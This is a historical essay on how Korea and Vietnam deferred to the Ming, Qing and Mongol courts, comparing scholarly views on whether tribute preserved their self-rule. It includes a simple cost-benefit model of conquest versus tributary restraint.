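The Ming made their heaviest demands on Korea in the early fifteenth century. The annual tribute included 150 taels of gold and 700 of silver. According to Larsen, Korea found this so hard to supply that Koreans melted down Buddhist images. The Ming dropped the requirement in 1429 and accepted other goods instead. They also wanted horses for their wars against the Mongols. Tsai writes that Sejong sent 10,000 in 1423 alone and received silver and several thousand bolts of silk in return. Because the Ming paid, this was closer to a compulsory sale than a tax.

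The demands for people were harsher. Peterson (2019) notes that Korea had earlier sent women to the Mongol court in China, where one of them became the mother of an emperor. The early Ming continued the practice, and Joseon sent them 114 women between 1408 and 1433. Sixteen were young women chosen for the imperial harem, and the rest were servants, cooks and singers. The Joseon court banned weddings while its officials looked for candidates. Lady Gwon, who was in the first group, became the Yongle emperor's highest-ranking concubine, and he gave her father a senior court post. Tsai reports that the emperor selected another 28 women in 1424, but he died that summer, so many of them may never have left Korea.

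After his death, the court killed about thirty people to accompany him, including Lady Han, a twenty-five-year-old Korean concubine. Peterson points out that the story is recorded in the Joseon court annals but not in any Chinese history.

The emperor also seems to have kept some of his requests off paper. According to *영락제의 말과 글*, a Korean study of his messages to Joseon, his written edicts dealt with public business such as horses, the Jurchens and the return of deserters, while eunuchs orally delivered his requests for beautiful women and food he liked. The edicts alone therefore make him look like a much more proper Confucian superior than he was.

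The Ming also demanded boys to serve as palace eunuchs, some of whom later returned to Korea as Ming envoys. The Ming punished Koreans for badly worded letters. Larsen reports that some of them died in Chinese prisons and others came home with facial tattoos marking them as criminals.

Larsen dates the end of all these practices to 1479. Ordinary tributary relations then lasted until the Japanese invasion of 1592, a period of 113 of the 252 years that Joseon and the Ming coexisted. During the war, Ming commanders often ignored the Korean king, their soldiers ravaged the countryside, and their negotiators disregarded Korean interests. One Ming negotiator told the Japanese that Korea was Ming territory, and the Japanese negotiator contradicted him.

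Larsen concludes that Confucian talk of mutual obligation was a "comforting fiction" covering an unequal and coercive relationship. He is right about the coercion, and his dates make it hard to call the harsh periods brief exceptions. But Korea kept most of its self-rule despite serious losses of wealth and people, because most of these demands did not change who governed it. The king still decided which taxes would pay for the gold, and his officials gathered the girls from whom the Ming envoys chose.

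### Crimes across the Yalu

Under the Qing, Chinese authority reached Korean subjects mainly in cases of border crime. Jaymin Kim's *Between Imperial and Tributary Sovereignty* traces the rules for these cases to the settlement of 1637, which separated Qing subjects from Joseon subjects, confirmed the Yalu as the boundary, and made certain acts in the borderlands criminal. The two states handled cases under these principles for the next two centuries.

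The king's courts judged Koreans under the king's law for crimes inside Korea. But Koreans often crossed the river illegally to dig ginseng. If they crossed the river or harmed a Qing subject, Joseon had to investigate and report to the Board of Rites, and the emperor could confirm or reduce the sentence. Joseon had no matching power over Qing subjects, whom it normally had to send back for trial. In 1685, after Korean ginseng diggers shot at a Qing surveying party, the emperor even fined King Sukjong 20,000 taels of silver.

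Western diplomats had no category for this arrangement. Kim quotes William Rockhill, an American who asked in 1889 whether Korea was "an integral part of the Chinese empire" or a sovereign state. Rockhill assumed that it could not be both. The term "elastic sovereignty", from the title of Kim's later dissertation, *Asymmetry and Elastic Sovereignty in the Qing Tributary World* (2018), suits Korea better, because the king had almost complete authority over ordinary crime at home and much less over crime that affected the Qing.

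### Vietnam's laws, wars and tributaries

Yu (2009), in *Vietnam-China Relations in the 19th Century*, calls Vietnam under the Nguyễn "a fully independent country" for which tribute was a formality. The dynasty's founder proclaimed himself emperor and adopted a reign title in 1802, before the Qing had recognized him. His law code of 1815 was almost an exact copy of the Qing one, by his own choice. In 1839 his son Minh Mạng had a jade seal made with the title "Son of Heaven", which he used on all state papers except letters to the Qing.

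The Nguyễn court called its missions tribute in letters to Beijing, but at home it called the relationship *bang giao*, or exchanges between states, and said that its envoys were "going to the Qing". Yu finds that an older court chronicle also never describes Vietnam's own missions as tribute, though it uses the word for missions from Champa and Cambodia.

Vietnam's wars are stronger evidence of self-rule than its vocabulary, because Beijing could hardly have missed them. Vietnam was free to conquer Champa, a fellow tributary whose deference to China did not save it. Champa was the more eager tributary of the Ming. Tsai writes that it sent more missions than any other country in Southeast Asia, sometimes two a year. In 1371 its king acknowledged Ming overlordship on a sheet of gold leaf, and in 1386 his heir personally delivered 54 elephants. Yet when a Vietnamese army invaded in 1470 and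 took the Cham king and his family prisoner, the Ming did nothing effective to help. Minh Mạng absorbed the last Cham territory in 1832.

Vietnam also received tribute. Cambodia's king accepted investiture from the Nguyễn emperor and was to send tribute every three years. The Lao kingdom of Luang Prabang sent missions in 1831 and 1833, when it wanted protection from Siam. Vietnam's rules for these missions were much like China's, specifying dates, routes, goods and the number of envoys.

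The Nguyễn court's official list of tributaries was partly fictional. Its thirteen entries in 1815 included Britain, France and Burma. Burma had no contact with the Nguyễn until the 1820s, when it asked them to break off relations with Siam and addressed them as an equal. Two more entries, "Water Haven" and "Fire Haven", were upland peoples who came to trade and whose languages had no word for tribute. The list shows how easily a court could record visitors as subordinates, as the Qing did with Lord Macartney.

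In the mid-1830s the Vietnamese emperor Minh Mạng put Cambodia, his own tributary, under Vietnamese administration. The Cambodians revolted, and his successor withdrew the army in 1841. Minh Mạng knew the Confucian duties of a superior as well as any Qing emperor, but he didn't practise restraint towards Cambodia, and the Qing did not make him do so.

China interfered most in who ruled Vietnam. After the Lê recovered the capital in 1592, the Mạc retreated to Cao Bằng, a province on the Chinese border. Yu writes that they survived there until 1677 because first the Ming and then the Qing protected them. Chinese support therefore kept the Lê government from controlling part of its own country for 85 years. Yu's phrase "fully independent" fits the nineteenth century but is too strong for the seventeenth.

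Some of Vietnam's later freedom came from Chinese indifference. The Qing sent only a provincial judge from Guangxi to invest the Nguyễn rulers. Around the time of the Opium War of 1839–1842, a rumour spread in China that Vietnam had crushed the British navy in 1808. No such battle had taken place, but officials seriously discussed asking for Vietnamese naval help.

### Whether the deference was sincere

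Kang thinks China's neighbours really accepted its rank. He has challenged sceptics to show that the neighbours were "placating China culturally while inwardly seething with resentment". In reply, Hui cites King Gongmin, who threw away the Ming stone, and King Taejong, who complained that he had to hold back his anger. These are good examples, but both come from the first decades of the Ming, when relations were at their worst.

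*Beyond the Bronze Pillars* (2005), by the historian Liam Kelley, makes the fullest case that Vietnamese deference was sincere. Kelley examines poems that Vietnamese envoys wrote on their journeys to China. He argues that the envoys believed in a common civilization centred on China and accepted their country's lower place in it. He thinks modern historians who find defiance in the relationship are reading later nationalism into it.

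The poems show that educated Vietnamese cared deeply about being civilized by Chinese standards. They are weaker evidence of what Vietnam's rulers believed, partly because writing good verse was an envoy's job, and poems written for the other side to admire are unlikely to express much resentment. Yu quotes an 1840 edict in which Minh Mạng required envoys to have literary skill because they had to compete with Chinese and Korean scholars. Korean poetry had a similar use. In 1450 the Ming sent a famous writer, Ni Qian, to Seoul, and Cha describes the contests that followed as a new form of diplomacy.

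Court records have the opposite bias. The Nguyễn annals celebrate rulers who called themselves emperor, so the compilers had strong reason to play down submission. The Joseon annals are somewhat more reliable on this point because historians compiled them after each king's death and kept them from his successors. They include angry remarks about the Ming as well as many expressions of loyalty.

Private habits are better evidence of what Koreans believed. After the Ming fell, Korean scholars kept dating private papers by Ming reigns and called Qing envoys "barbarian messengers". They plainly resented the Qing, but they were also honouring a Chinese emperor when they had nothing to gain from him. They objected to being under a Manchu emperor, but many still believed in the imperial office.

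The Vietnamese evidence suggests pride rather than belief in China's superiority. Minh Mạng thought Qing dress barbaric and the Qianlong emperor's poems unrefined, and Nguyễn rulers sometimes called their own subjects "Han people", a name for the Chinese. But Minh Mạng cared about rank. In 1840 he learned that the Qing had placed his envoys below those of Korea, Laos, Siam and Liuqiu. He could accept ranking below Korea, "a nation of letters", but not below Laos, which was his own tributary. He said Vietnam should leave the tributary system and take the consequences if it happened again.

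He did not leave, even though he correctly predicted that year that the Qing would lose to Britain. Neither Korea nor Vietnam had broken away by 1870, even as the Qing weakened, which suggests that fear was not the only thing holding resentful tributaries in place. Vietnam sent no missions for sixteen years during the Taiping Rebellion (1850–1864), a civil war that devastated southern China, but it resumed them in 1868. The relationship still brought Vietnam books, medicine and recognition of its rulers, and by then it required so little in return that practical interest could explain its survival, even without much sincere deference.

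### What deference cost

After 1428, tributary status was mostly a loss of dignity for Vietnam. From 1839 it owed tribute only once every four years, and the Qing halved the amount. Until Tự Đức's reign, though, each Nguyễn ruler still had to travel from the capital, Huế, to Hanoi to receive investiture. In 1849 an official complained that the journey was expensive and hurt the dynasty's reputation, and the Qing agreed to send their envoy to Huế instead. Direct Chinese rule had been a far heavier burden. During the Ming occupation, the emperor took about 10,000 fans a year from Vietnam by Tsai's figures, along with silk, sandalwood and feathers, and his officials told the Vietnamese how to dress and wear their hair.

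Korea gave much more. It sent horses, metal and people to the early Ming, and after 1637 the Manchus demanded captives, troops and goods. Even in the calmer years that followed, its missions gave more than they received. Its kings governed at home but had to consider Beijing's reaction before dealing with anyone in Manchuria.

"Autonomous" is therefore accurate for Vietnam in nearly everything except disputes over the throne. For Korea it is accurate for domestic government but not for policy towards Manchuria, and it leaves out how much the Ming and the early Qing took. Korea was more obedient than Vietnam, but had less self-rule and gave up more. This was probably because Korea lay close to Beijing and lost a war to the Manchus, whereas Vietnam was far away and had driven out a Ming army, rather than because Korea was obedient.

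## Why China held back

If Vietnam owed its greater freedom to distance and a successful war, then deference may have done little to restrain China. The best evidence on this comes from the early Ming, because the first emperor wrote down why his heirs should not invade their neighbours, and his son then invaded one of them.

### The fifteen countries

The Hongwu emperor (r. 1368–1398) left his descendants a kind of family law, the *August Ming Ancestral Injunctions*, and forbade them to change it. One passage, which Baldanza translates, names fifteen countries they must not attack. The list includes Korea and Vietnam, as well as Japan, Champa, Cambodia, Siam, Java and several other island and coastal states.

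He gave practical reasons. Mountains and seas separated these countries from China, their land would not support the Chinese, and their people would not make useful subjects. If they raided China's borders they would regret it, but China would also suffer if it went to war rashly. He feared that later emperors would rely on China's wealth, become "greedy for transient military triumphs", and get people killed for nothing. But he thought China had to keep troops ready for the peoples of the north-west, because they lived close by and were always fighting. Baldanza suspects he also had in mind the Mongols' disastrous campaigns in Japan and Vietnam.

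None of these reasons involves tribute. Japan is on the list even though, as Hui notes, a Japanese prince wrote to the Ming in 1382 that the world "does not belong to a single ruler" and asked why the Japanese should kneel. Many other foreign rulers also showed little deference. According to *The Mandate of Heaven and The Great Ming Code*, a study of early Ming law, 22 of the 38 countries that reportedly sent tribute in Hongwu's reign did so only once.

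Vietnam's deference did earn it goodwill. It was the first foreign state to congratulate the new Ming dynasty, in 1369, and Ming officials still mentioned this at the end of the dynasty. Korea, under the Goryeo dynasty, kept up its ties with the Mongols instead, and its relations with the Hongwu emperor were bad. Yet it got the same formal protection as Vietnam.

Hongwu also held back when Vietnam disobeyed him. In 1396 the native chief of Siming, a prefecture in Guangxi, complained that the Vietnamese had seized five of his districts. Ming envoys told the Vietnamese court to return the land, which they said had belonged to Siming since a Chinese general's expedition in 43 CE. The Vietnamese replied that the border had moved many times since then. In a respectful letter they called Vietnam the "lesser country" and asked the emperor to treat it and Siming equally, since both served him. But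 they kept the land. Some officials in Nanjing wanted war. Hongwu answered that barbarians had always fought each other and that the Vietnamese would eventually bring disaster on themselves, so China should wait.

*The Mandate of Heaven and The Great Ming Code* mentions several possible reasons for this decision, including frontier strategy, the economy, Vietnam's strength, and the emperor's age and health. It gives most weight to the emperor's view that this was a quarrel between two barbarian peoples, even though one of them lived inside his empire.

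The Ming view of Vietnam doesn't fit well with the idea that shared culture protected it. Hongwu thought of Vietnam as a land of snakes, poisonous mists and barefoot people, where proper rites and music did not yet exist. According to the history blog leminhkhai, some Ming officials thought the Vietnamese were barbarians and that China should therefore leave them outside the empire. Others argued that Vietnam should be a province again because it had belonged to the Han and Tang empires. In this debate, the more Chinese Vietnam seemed, the stronger the case for annexing it.

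### The invasion of 1406

Hongwu's son, the Yongle emperor, invaded Vietnam eight years after his father's death. Hồ Quý Ly, a powerful minister, had deposed the last Trần king in 1400. Yongle nevertheless invested Hồ's son as king in the winter of 1403, according to *Perpetual Happiness*.

By then the emperor was already hearing complaints about Vietnam. In August 1403 envoys from Champa asked him to order the Vietnamese to stop attacking their country, and he agreed. In 1404 petitioners from the borderlands accused Vietnam of occupying land their families had held for generations. Both complaints appear in the Ming court's chronicle, in entries the historian Geoff Wade translated in *Southeast Asia in the Ming Shi-lu*.

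Then a man whom the Ming accepted as a grandson of the old Trần royal family reached their court. The Hồ apologized, asked for him back and promised to serve him as their lord. The Yongle emperor sent him home with an escort in 1406, but the Hồ's men ambushed the party and killed him. Kang and colleagues quote the furious emperor asking what his armies were for if not to punish this.

Yongle's orders to his generals in July 1406, in Wade's translation, describe a limited war. He accused the Hồ of murdering kings, attacking Champa, crossing the Chinese border and overtaxing the Vietnamese. The generals were to capture the Hồ family, spare anyone who surrendered, put a "worthy male descendant" of the Trần on the throne and then withdraw. The army numbered 215,000, according to Kang and colleagues. (*Perpetual Happiness* gives a figure of 800,000 but describes this as a likely Ming exaggeration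 meant to frighten the enemy.) By June 1407 the army had captured Hồ Quý Ly and his sons.

A group of Vietnamese officials and elders then petitioned Yongle to make the country part of the empire, and he accepted at once. He restored its Han dynasty name, Jiaozhi, and divided it into fifteen prefectures and 210 counties. He doesn't seem to have expected a long war. In another order that Wade translated, from November 1407, he told his commander to bring the army home once the province was secure.

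A rival claimant requested China's intervention, and the invasion targeted Hồ's son, whom Yongle had invested as king. Kang and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that China intervened "at the request of the properly invested Vietnamese leader", who they say was facing a rebellion. A few sentences later, they themselves report that a member of the Trần family asked China to overthrow the usurper.

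The difference matters because they use the war as evidence that a subordinate state in a stable hierarchy welcomes intervention by its superior. An invitation from a rival shows only that some Vietnamese wanted the Hồ removed, and a foreign army can usually find exiles to invite it. The petition for annexation came after the Ming army had won.

The punitive expedition did not clearly break Hongwu's law against raising troops "for no reason", because the ambush gave China a reason. The annexation is much harder to reconcile with that law, since Hongwu had said that foreign land would not pay for itself. *Ming China and Southeast Asia in the 15th Century* (Wade 2004) places the invasion beside two other Ming ventures of the period, the absorption of Tai states in the Southeast Asian uplands and the great fleets sent to the Indian Ocean. This suggests that the emperor's ambition mattered at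 least as much as anything the Hồ had done.

Yongle also had a chance to return to his original plan. The rebel Trần Ngỗi claimed the throne soon after the annexation. Vietnamese annals describe him as a Trần prince, while Chinese sources call him a minor official. After the Ming captured and executed him, his nephew Trần Quý Khoáng took over the revolt, sent tribute and asked Yongle to recognize him as king. Yongle offered him only a post in the provincial government, and the fighting resumed.

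Yongle's refusal to recognize Trần Quý Khoáng as king is the best single piece of evidence that deference alone did not restrain China. In 1406 Yongle had said he wanted a tributary king from the old royal house, and Trần Quý Khoáng later offered to be one. The emperor may have doubted his ancestry, but by then he also held Vietnam as a province and preferred to keep it.

### What the province cost

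Vietnam had a lot to offer a conqueror. *Perpetual Happiness* reports that the new province had more than 5.5 million people and 13.6 million piculs of stored grain (a picul was roughly what a man could carry). Baldanza writes that the Ming also sent 7,700 Vietnamese artisans to Nanjing, and that one of Hồ Quý Ly's captured sons later made firearms for the Ming.

But the province was very hard to hold. Trần Ngỗi's men badly defeated a Ming army of 40,000 and killed the minister of war. Zhang Fu, the general who had conquered the country, had to come back with 47,000 men in 1409, and again in 1411. After he captured Trần Quý Khoáng in 1414, 31 more rebel leaders appeared over the next ten years.

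The Ming court received only modest amounts of goods from occupied Vietnam. In the best recorded year, 1420, they included 2,265 bolts of silk. The Song had once paid the Jin about a hundred times as much silk every year, though the Jin had no garrison in southern China. The comparison is rough, because the Vietnamese also paid taxes in grain, salt and fish, but it shows that a stronger state could sometimes get more from a frightened neighbour than from an occupied one.

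Lê Lợi, a local chief who had served under the Ming, began the last revolt in 1418. It nearly failed. He suffered a crushing defeat in 1422 and asked for peace, and in 1423 hunger and exhaustion forced him to disband his men. Yongle's death in 1424, on his way back from fighting the Mongols, encouraged the rebels. Yongle's successor offered Lê Lợi the post of prefect, but he refused it.

In March 1427 the court ordered more than 40,000 additional troops to Vietnam. They included 10,000 men who had sailed with the fleets to the Indian Ocean, according to the order that Wade translated. Some soldiers in Sichuan invented a rebellion at home to avoid the posting. Later that year Lê Lợi defeated the relief army at the Chi Lăng pass, near the border. Kang and colleagues put the defeated force at 100,000, which may be too high.

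The Xuande emperor, Yongle's grandson, concluded that the province was not worth its cost. Hui, drawing on Yuan-kang Wang's research, adds that the emperor noted that Vietnam had been a burden to the Han dynasty. But the Ming commander left without waiting for orders, so defeat on the ground ended Ming rule there at least as much as the emperor's judgment did.

Officially, 86,640 people returned. Hui treats this figure as the size of the army, but in the record Wade translated, it also includes officials, clerks and families, so the Ming were evacuating a colonial administration as well as a garrison.

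### The winners who apologized

After defeating the Ming, the strongest state in Asia, Lê Lợi immediately asked to become their tributary. Kang and colleagues quote him telling the Ming that he would "be content with my rank of vassal and pay tribute".

The blog leminhkhai lists some of the letters that followed, which survive in the collected writings of the scholar Nguyễn Trãi. In one, the Vietnamese apologize to the Ming, and in others they thank the emperor for his mercy and for investing their ruler, present tribute, and congratulate members of the imperial family. Nguyễn Trãi adjusted his arguments to his readers. He told a Ming officer that Vietnam was not Chinese land because the emperors of antiquity had never ruled that far. In a proclamation to the Vietnamese, he wrote that their own dynasties had "each empired over a region" just as the Han, Tang, Song and Yuan had.

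The blog argues that Lê Lợi never sought independence, because he returned to an unequal relationship instead of asking other states to treat him as an equal. That is right about his formal status, but he did not invite back the Chinese officials and soldiers he had fought for ten years to remove from his country.

The Ming were grudging about the title. The emperor wrote that he was putting Lê Lợi "temporarily" in charge of the country, and recognition came only in 1431. Even so, the letters gave the emperor a respectable way out of a lost war, which he could describe as forgiving a repentant subject.

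Vietnamese rulers had done something similar before and would do it again.

| Chinese invasion | How it ended | What the Vietnamese ruler did next |
|---|---|---|
| Song, 981 | The Vietnamese drove the army back | Sent tribute in 983 |
| Mongol Yuan, 1287 | The Vietnamese defeated the invasion | Sent a tribute mission promptly |
| Ming, 1406–1427 | The Ming withdrew after losing their relief army | Apologized and resumed tribute |
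| Qing, 1788–1789 | The Vietnamese routed the army | Apologized and sent tribute |

The Qing war began when Tây Sơn rebels led by Nguyễn Huệ threatened the last Lê king, whose mother appealed to Beijing. The Qianlong emperor took his duty to an invested king seriously and approved a limited expedition. It returned the king to his palace and was preparing to leave when Nguyễn Huệ attacked and drove it out. Nguyễn Huệ's scholars then quickly made peace. Kang and colleagues write that the Chinese "left immediately", a phrase that obscures their defeat.

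This war fits Kang's view better than the 1406 war does. The request came from the family of a king the Qing had actually invested, and Qianlong did not try to annex anything. The Lê king's legitimacy brought him a Qing army, but after that army lost, Qianlong stopped supporting him and within a year had invested Nguyễn Huệ instead.

In all four cases the deference came after the fighting, so it can't have defeated the invasion, but it probably helped to prevent another. An emperor who has lost a war has a reason to send another army, to show that nobody can defy him, and a humble letter from the winner weakens that reason. It is hard to prove that the Ming or the Qing would otherwise have returned, but the Vietnamese evidently thought the letters were worth writing.

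### Did China learn from its defeats?

Hui thinks these defeats explain the long peace. Chinese emperors repeatedly tried to conquer Korea and Vietnam, failed with heavy losses, and then left them alone until a later dynasty tried again and failed too. She quotes the political scientist Alex Vuving, who calls the peace between China and Vietnam "the institutionalization of the memories of war".

Her earlier examples come from Korea. The Sui dynasty invaded the northern Korean kingdom of Koguryo between 598 and 614, and took so much grain, labour and livestock for its campaigns that peasants already suffering from flood and drought rebelled. The dynasty soon collapsed. The Tang conquered Koguryo in 668, but only with the help of Silla, another Korean kingdom. Silla then took the territory for itself while Tibetans and Turks were attacking the Tang elsewhere.

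Hui considers the Ming defeat in Vietnam a turning point. Earlier dynasties had lost Vietnam when they were weak and could imagine recovering it once they were strong again. The Ming lost it at the height of their power and afterwards stopped regarding it as a lost province.

Kang answers that if China had wanted to conquer Vietnam but could not, its officials would have left records of debates about whether an invasion could succeed. Hui replies that Hongwu's warnings and Xuande's reasons for withdrawing are such records. I think her argument is stronger. Officials may stop debating an invasion because they think it wrong or because they remember how badly the last one went, so a lack of recorded debate doesn't favour either explanation. In any case, the debate didn't end, since the Ming court seriously considered war with Vietnam again in the 1530s.

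Her argument also weakens Kang's best Korean example, the Ming army's departure after the Japanese invasions of the 1590s. She cites Yuan-kang Wang's figures, which put the war's cost to the Ming at more than 7.8 million taels of silver, about two years of state income. The Ming army had also long been in decline. Both problems gave the government good reason to bring its troops home, whatever it thought of Korea's loyalty.

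The Manchus left Korea's king on his throne in 1637 even though they had just won the war, so failure doesn't explain their restraint. A king who could meet their terms was more useful to them than a province, because the terms gave them much of what they wanted without the work of governing Korea, and they were more interested in conquering China.

The lesson also didn't last long. Hongwu made it written family law, and his son ignored it within a decade. Hui herself says that Chinese leaders repeatedly failed to learn from history. Memory that weak is unlikely to have kept the peace with Vietnam for more than three centuries by itself.

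### Threats from the north, and the case of Yunnan

China also needed its troops to guard against enemies on the steppe, but this can't be the main reason for the long peace. Troops in Hanoi could not defend Beijing, and Yongle was fighting the Mongols during much of the Vietnamese revolt, which helps to explain why the Ming struggled in Vietnam. Yet the Mongol threat did not stop Yongle from invading in 1406. The Qing had destroyed their last great steppe rival by 1757, but when they sent an army into Vietnam thirty years later, they made no attempt to keep the country.

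Hongwu was very cautious about Vietnam, but he conquered Yunnan, on Vietnam's north-western border, in 1382 and soon sent more than three quarters of a million soldiers to settle there. Yunnan's ruler was a Mongol prince with an army left over from the dynasty that Hongwu had just overthrown, and Baldanza thinks this danger was the reason for the conquest. The prince had also refused to use the Ming calendar, so one could instead say that he lost his country because he would not defer.

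The case of the local chiefs of the south-west is more informative. They accepted Ming titles and seals, sent tribute, and for a time governed their own people. Then Ming officials began to interfere in their promotions, punishments and inheritance, and gradually replaced many of them with appointed administrators despite their deference. Hui points out that the Mongols had already destroyed the kingdom of Dali, which once ruled the region, so no state remained to organize resistance, and that Chinese settlers eventually outnumbered the locals.

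Kang could object that the Ming regarded the chiefs as part of the empire and the king of Vietnam as a foreign ruler, so the two were never owed the same treatment. That is true, but it mostly leaves open why the Ming regarded Vietnam as foreign. They treated Vietnam as part of the empire too when they annexed it in 1407, and as foreign again only after they lost the war.

Legitimacy seems to have influenced when China intervened in Vietnam, but the cost of fighting and occupation explains much better why it left.

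### A model of when deference matters

A simple model can show how deference and cost might work together. It is my own illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose an emperor can either conquer a neighbour or leave it as a tributary. Conquest brings him *y* a year in taxes and goods, but the war costs *c* once and garrisons cost *g* a year. If he leaves the neighbour alone, its deference is worth *t* to him each year, counting prestige, gifts and military help. He discounts the future by a factor *d*, so something worth 1 next year is worth *d* to him today. A yearly payment of *x* that starts today and continues forever is therefore worth *x*/(1 − *d*).

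Conquest pays if

(*y* − *g*)/(1 − *d*) − *c* > *t*/(1 − *d*).

Let *y* = 10, *c* = 30, *d* = 0.9 and *t* = 1. The total value of any yearly amount is then ten times that amount, so the neighbour's deference is worth 10. The result depends on the cost of the garrison.

| Yearly garrison cost | Total value of conquest | If the neighbour does not defer | If it defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −10 | He abstains | He abstains |
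| 6.5 | 5 | He conquers | He abstains |
| 5 | 20 | He conquers | He conquers |

Deference changes the decision only in the middle row. At a garrison cost of 8 the neighbour is safe whether or not it defers, and at 5 it loses its self-rule either way. Multiplying the inequality by (1 − *d*) gives the limits. Without deference, the emperor gains from conquest when *y* − *g* exceeds *c*(1 − *d*), which is 3 here. With deference, it must exceed *c*(1 − *d*) + *t*, which is 4. Deference therefore matters only when the garrison costs between 6 and 7 a year, a band whose width equals *t*, the amount deference is worth to the emperor each year.

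This fits several of the cases. Yongle probably thought Vietnam would be easy to hold, which would explain why he turned down Trần Quý Khoáng's tribute. He and his successors learned from the revolts that it was not, and Hui in effect argues that later emperors remembered how hard it had been. The Manchus got so many goods and troops from Korea that *t* was unusually large, but that kind of deference went beyond ceremony.

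We can't measure how strongly the memory of its losses in occupying Vietnam deterred China from invading again after 1428. If that memory was enough to deter China by itself, Vietnam's tribute missions made no difference to whether China would invade. If the decision was closer, the missions may have prevented an invasion.

The model also implies, less obviously, that a more patient emperor is more dangerous, because the cost of a war matters less to him beside the many years of revenue that follow it. If *d* rises to 0.95, the band moves to garrison costs between 7.5 and 8.5, and the neighbour in the middle row loses its protection.

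The model's most important omission is conscience. An emperor might think it wrong to attack an obedient king, and one could represent this as an addition to *c*. If the addition is large enough, he will not attack even when the garrison is cheap. Kang in effect believes it was large for most emperors. For Yongle, it was either small or disappeared once the Hồ gave him a grievance, and it did not return when a Trần claimant offered to submit.

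The commitment problem applied even to the strongest promise an emperor could make. Hongwu wrote a law meant to bind his descendants forever, but nobody could enforce it after he died. In the model, the weaker state doesn't need to believe any promise, because the emperor holds back whenever that is better for him. The protection lasts only as long as that is true. A new emperor may want glory more than his father did, a northern enemy may disappear, or settlers and better roads may make an occupation easier.

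A weaker court could give China more reason to hold back. Regular missions made leaving it alone more valuable to China, while fortifications and a population ready to fight made it harder to rule. King Taejong of Joseon therefore had good reason both to send missions and to prepare defenses.

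## What submission was worth when a new power arrived

A new power did not have to share a Chinese emperor's reasons for restraint. Between the thirteenth and nineteenth centuries, new powers several times defeated or challenged the superior to whom Korea, Vietnam or Liuqiu had deferred. If deference protected self-rule in general, it should have worked on these new powers too.

### Goryeo under the Mongols

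Mongol armies devastated Korea between 1231 and 1259 while the Goryeo court held out on an island off the west coast. The court then sent its crown prince to submit. He arrived at a lucky moment, because the Great Khan had just died and Khubilai was about to fight his brother for the succession. Khubilai took the prince's arrival as a sign of Heaven's favour, sent him home as king, and promised to let Korea keep its customs.

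According to Robinson's *Korea and the Fall of the Mongol Empire*, the Mongols still required allied rulers to hand over maps and tax registers, attend the Great Khan in person, give hostages, maintain relay stations for messengers, and supply troops on demand. Goryeo also sent timber, falcons, fish-skin boots, and monks to pray for the khan's long life. For the failed invasions of Japan in 1274 and 1281, it provided about 900 ships each time, along with thousands of soldiers and sailors. Mongol commissioners lived in Korea and watched over the government until 1278, when Khubilai withdrew them at the king's request.

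The two royal families also intermarried. Wong (2016), in *Mongol Princess Brides and their Political Power in the Koryŏ Court* (Koryŏ is another spelling of Goryeo), traces the marriages to a Korean request in 1271, which led to a wedding in 1274. Five of the next seven kings married Mongol princesses. A princess automatically became the principal queen, even if the king already had a wife, and her retainers later held posts in the Korean government. One princess, as queen dowager, presided over court assemblies in three reigns.

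The marriages gave Korean kings a place in the imperial family, but the Yuan court still deposed them when it wished. King Chungseon, a grandson of Khubilai, took the throne in 1298 and lost it within months. He spent the next ten years in the imperial guard at the Yuan capital, backed the winning side in a succession struggle in 1307, and regained his throne in 1308.

Goryeo therefore lost control of its succession and much of its control over its army, while its own officials went on collecting taxes and judging most cases. This was much less self-rule than Joseon later had, but the dynasty survived. The Mongols destroyed many other states. The ruler of the Xia submitted around 1210 but later refused to send troops for a distant campaign, and the Mongols came back and wiped out the state in 1227. After submitting, an ally had to keep supplying what the Mongols asked for.

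When the Ming drove the Yuan out of China in 1368, Goryeo had to guess which would last. King Gongmin had thrown off most Yuan control in 1356, yet he took nearly two years to recognize the Ming emperor, and he stayed in touch with the Yuan even then. After his murder in 1374, the court pledged loyalty to the Yuan again, and it reached an understanding with the Ming only in 1385. Robinson argues that the Ming took their idea of normal relations with Korea partly from Mongol practice. This would help explain why they demanded girls and eunuchs from early Joseon.

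### Why the Ming fought for Korea

Before he invaded Korea, Toyotomi Hideyoshi asked Joseon to let his army pass through to attack China, and said he wanted no Korean troops. King Seonjo refused, comparing Korea and China to child and parent (Otis 2014, *Sino-Korean Relations and the Ming-Qing Transition*). Refusing was both loyal and prudent, since helping Hideyoshi would have meant war with Korea's most powerful neighbour. In 1592 about 158,000 Japanese soldiers landed and took Seoul in three weeks.

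The Japanese routed the first Ming force, a few thousand men, at Pyongyang that summer. A second Ming army of about 40,000 retook the city early in 1593. The Ming sent a larger force when Hideyoshi invaded again in 1597, and the Japanese went home after he died the next year.

Estimates of what this cost the Ming vary widely. Otis, whose student paper relies on a general history of Korea by Michael Seth, gives 200,000 troops and 10 million taels of silver for the first invasion, and similar numbers for the second. Yuan-kang Wang estimates more than 7.8 million taels for the whole war. Otis's troop numbers in particular look too high, since 200,000 men would have outnumbered the Japanese invasion force.

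The Ming had a tributary duty to help Korea and a strong interest in doing so, because Hideyoshi had announced that he planned to invade China. Their conduct suggests that self-defence mattered more. Otis writes that they took the war seriously only when the Japanese threatened China's own border. Despite Korea's two centuries of obedient missions, some Ming officials suspected the Koreans of helping the invaders, because the Japanese had advanced so fast.

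Liuqiu was also a loyal tributary, but when a Japanese domain conquered it in 1609, the Ming sent no army. Liuqiu did not lie on the land route to Beijing, and the Ming had just paid for a long war in Korea.

I therefore doubt Otis's conclusion that Korea would have fallen without its tributary relationship. The Ming would probably have fought a Japanese army that reached the Yalu whether or not Korea was a tributary, and Korea's own navy did much to stop the invasion by cutting Japanese supply lines. But deference probably helped the Ming army. A friendly king provided food, troops and local knowledge, so the Ming could fight in Korea rather than on their own soil.

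The Ming also tried to satisfy Hideyoshi with a title. He had demanded four Korean provinces and a Ming princess. In 1596 Ming envoys instead invested him as king of Japan, and he invaded Korea again the next year. Investiture had helped to settle quarrels with Vietnamese rulers because they wanted recognition, but it did not give Hideyoshi the land he wanted.

### Joseon's late submission to the Manchus

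The next challenge came from the Jurchens, who later called themselves Manchus. In 1595 their leader Nurhaci proposed to Joseon that the two sides exchange official letters and respect each other's boundaries. Joseon kept its distance, partly because the Ming had forbidden such contacts.

King Gwanghaegun wanted to stay on terms with both the Ming and the Manchus. As *Comforting fictions* describes, he pointed out that Goryeo had once survived by paying tribute to both the Song and the Jin. His officials felt that Korea owed the Ming for their help against Japan, and they insisted on sending troops to a Ming campaign in 1619. The Manchus crushed the campaign, and in 1623 a pro-Ming faction deposed him.

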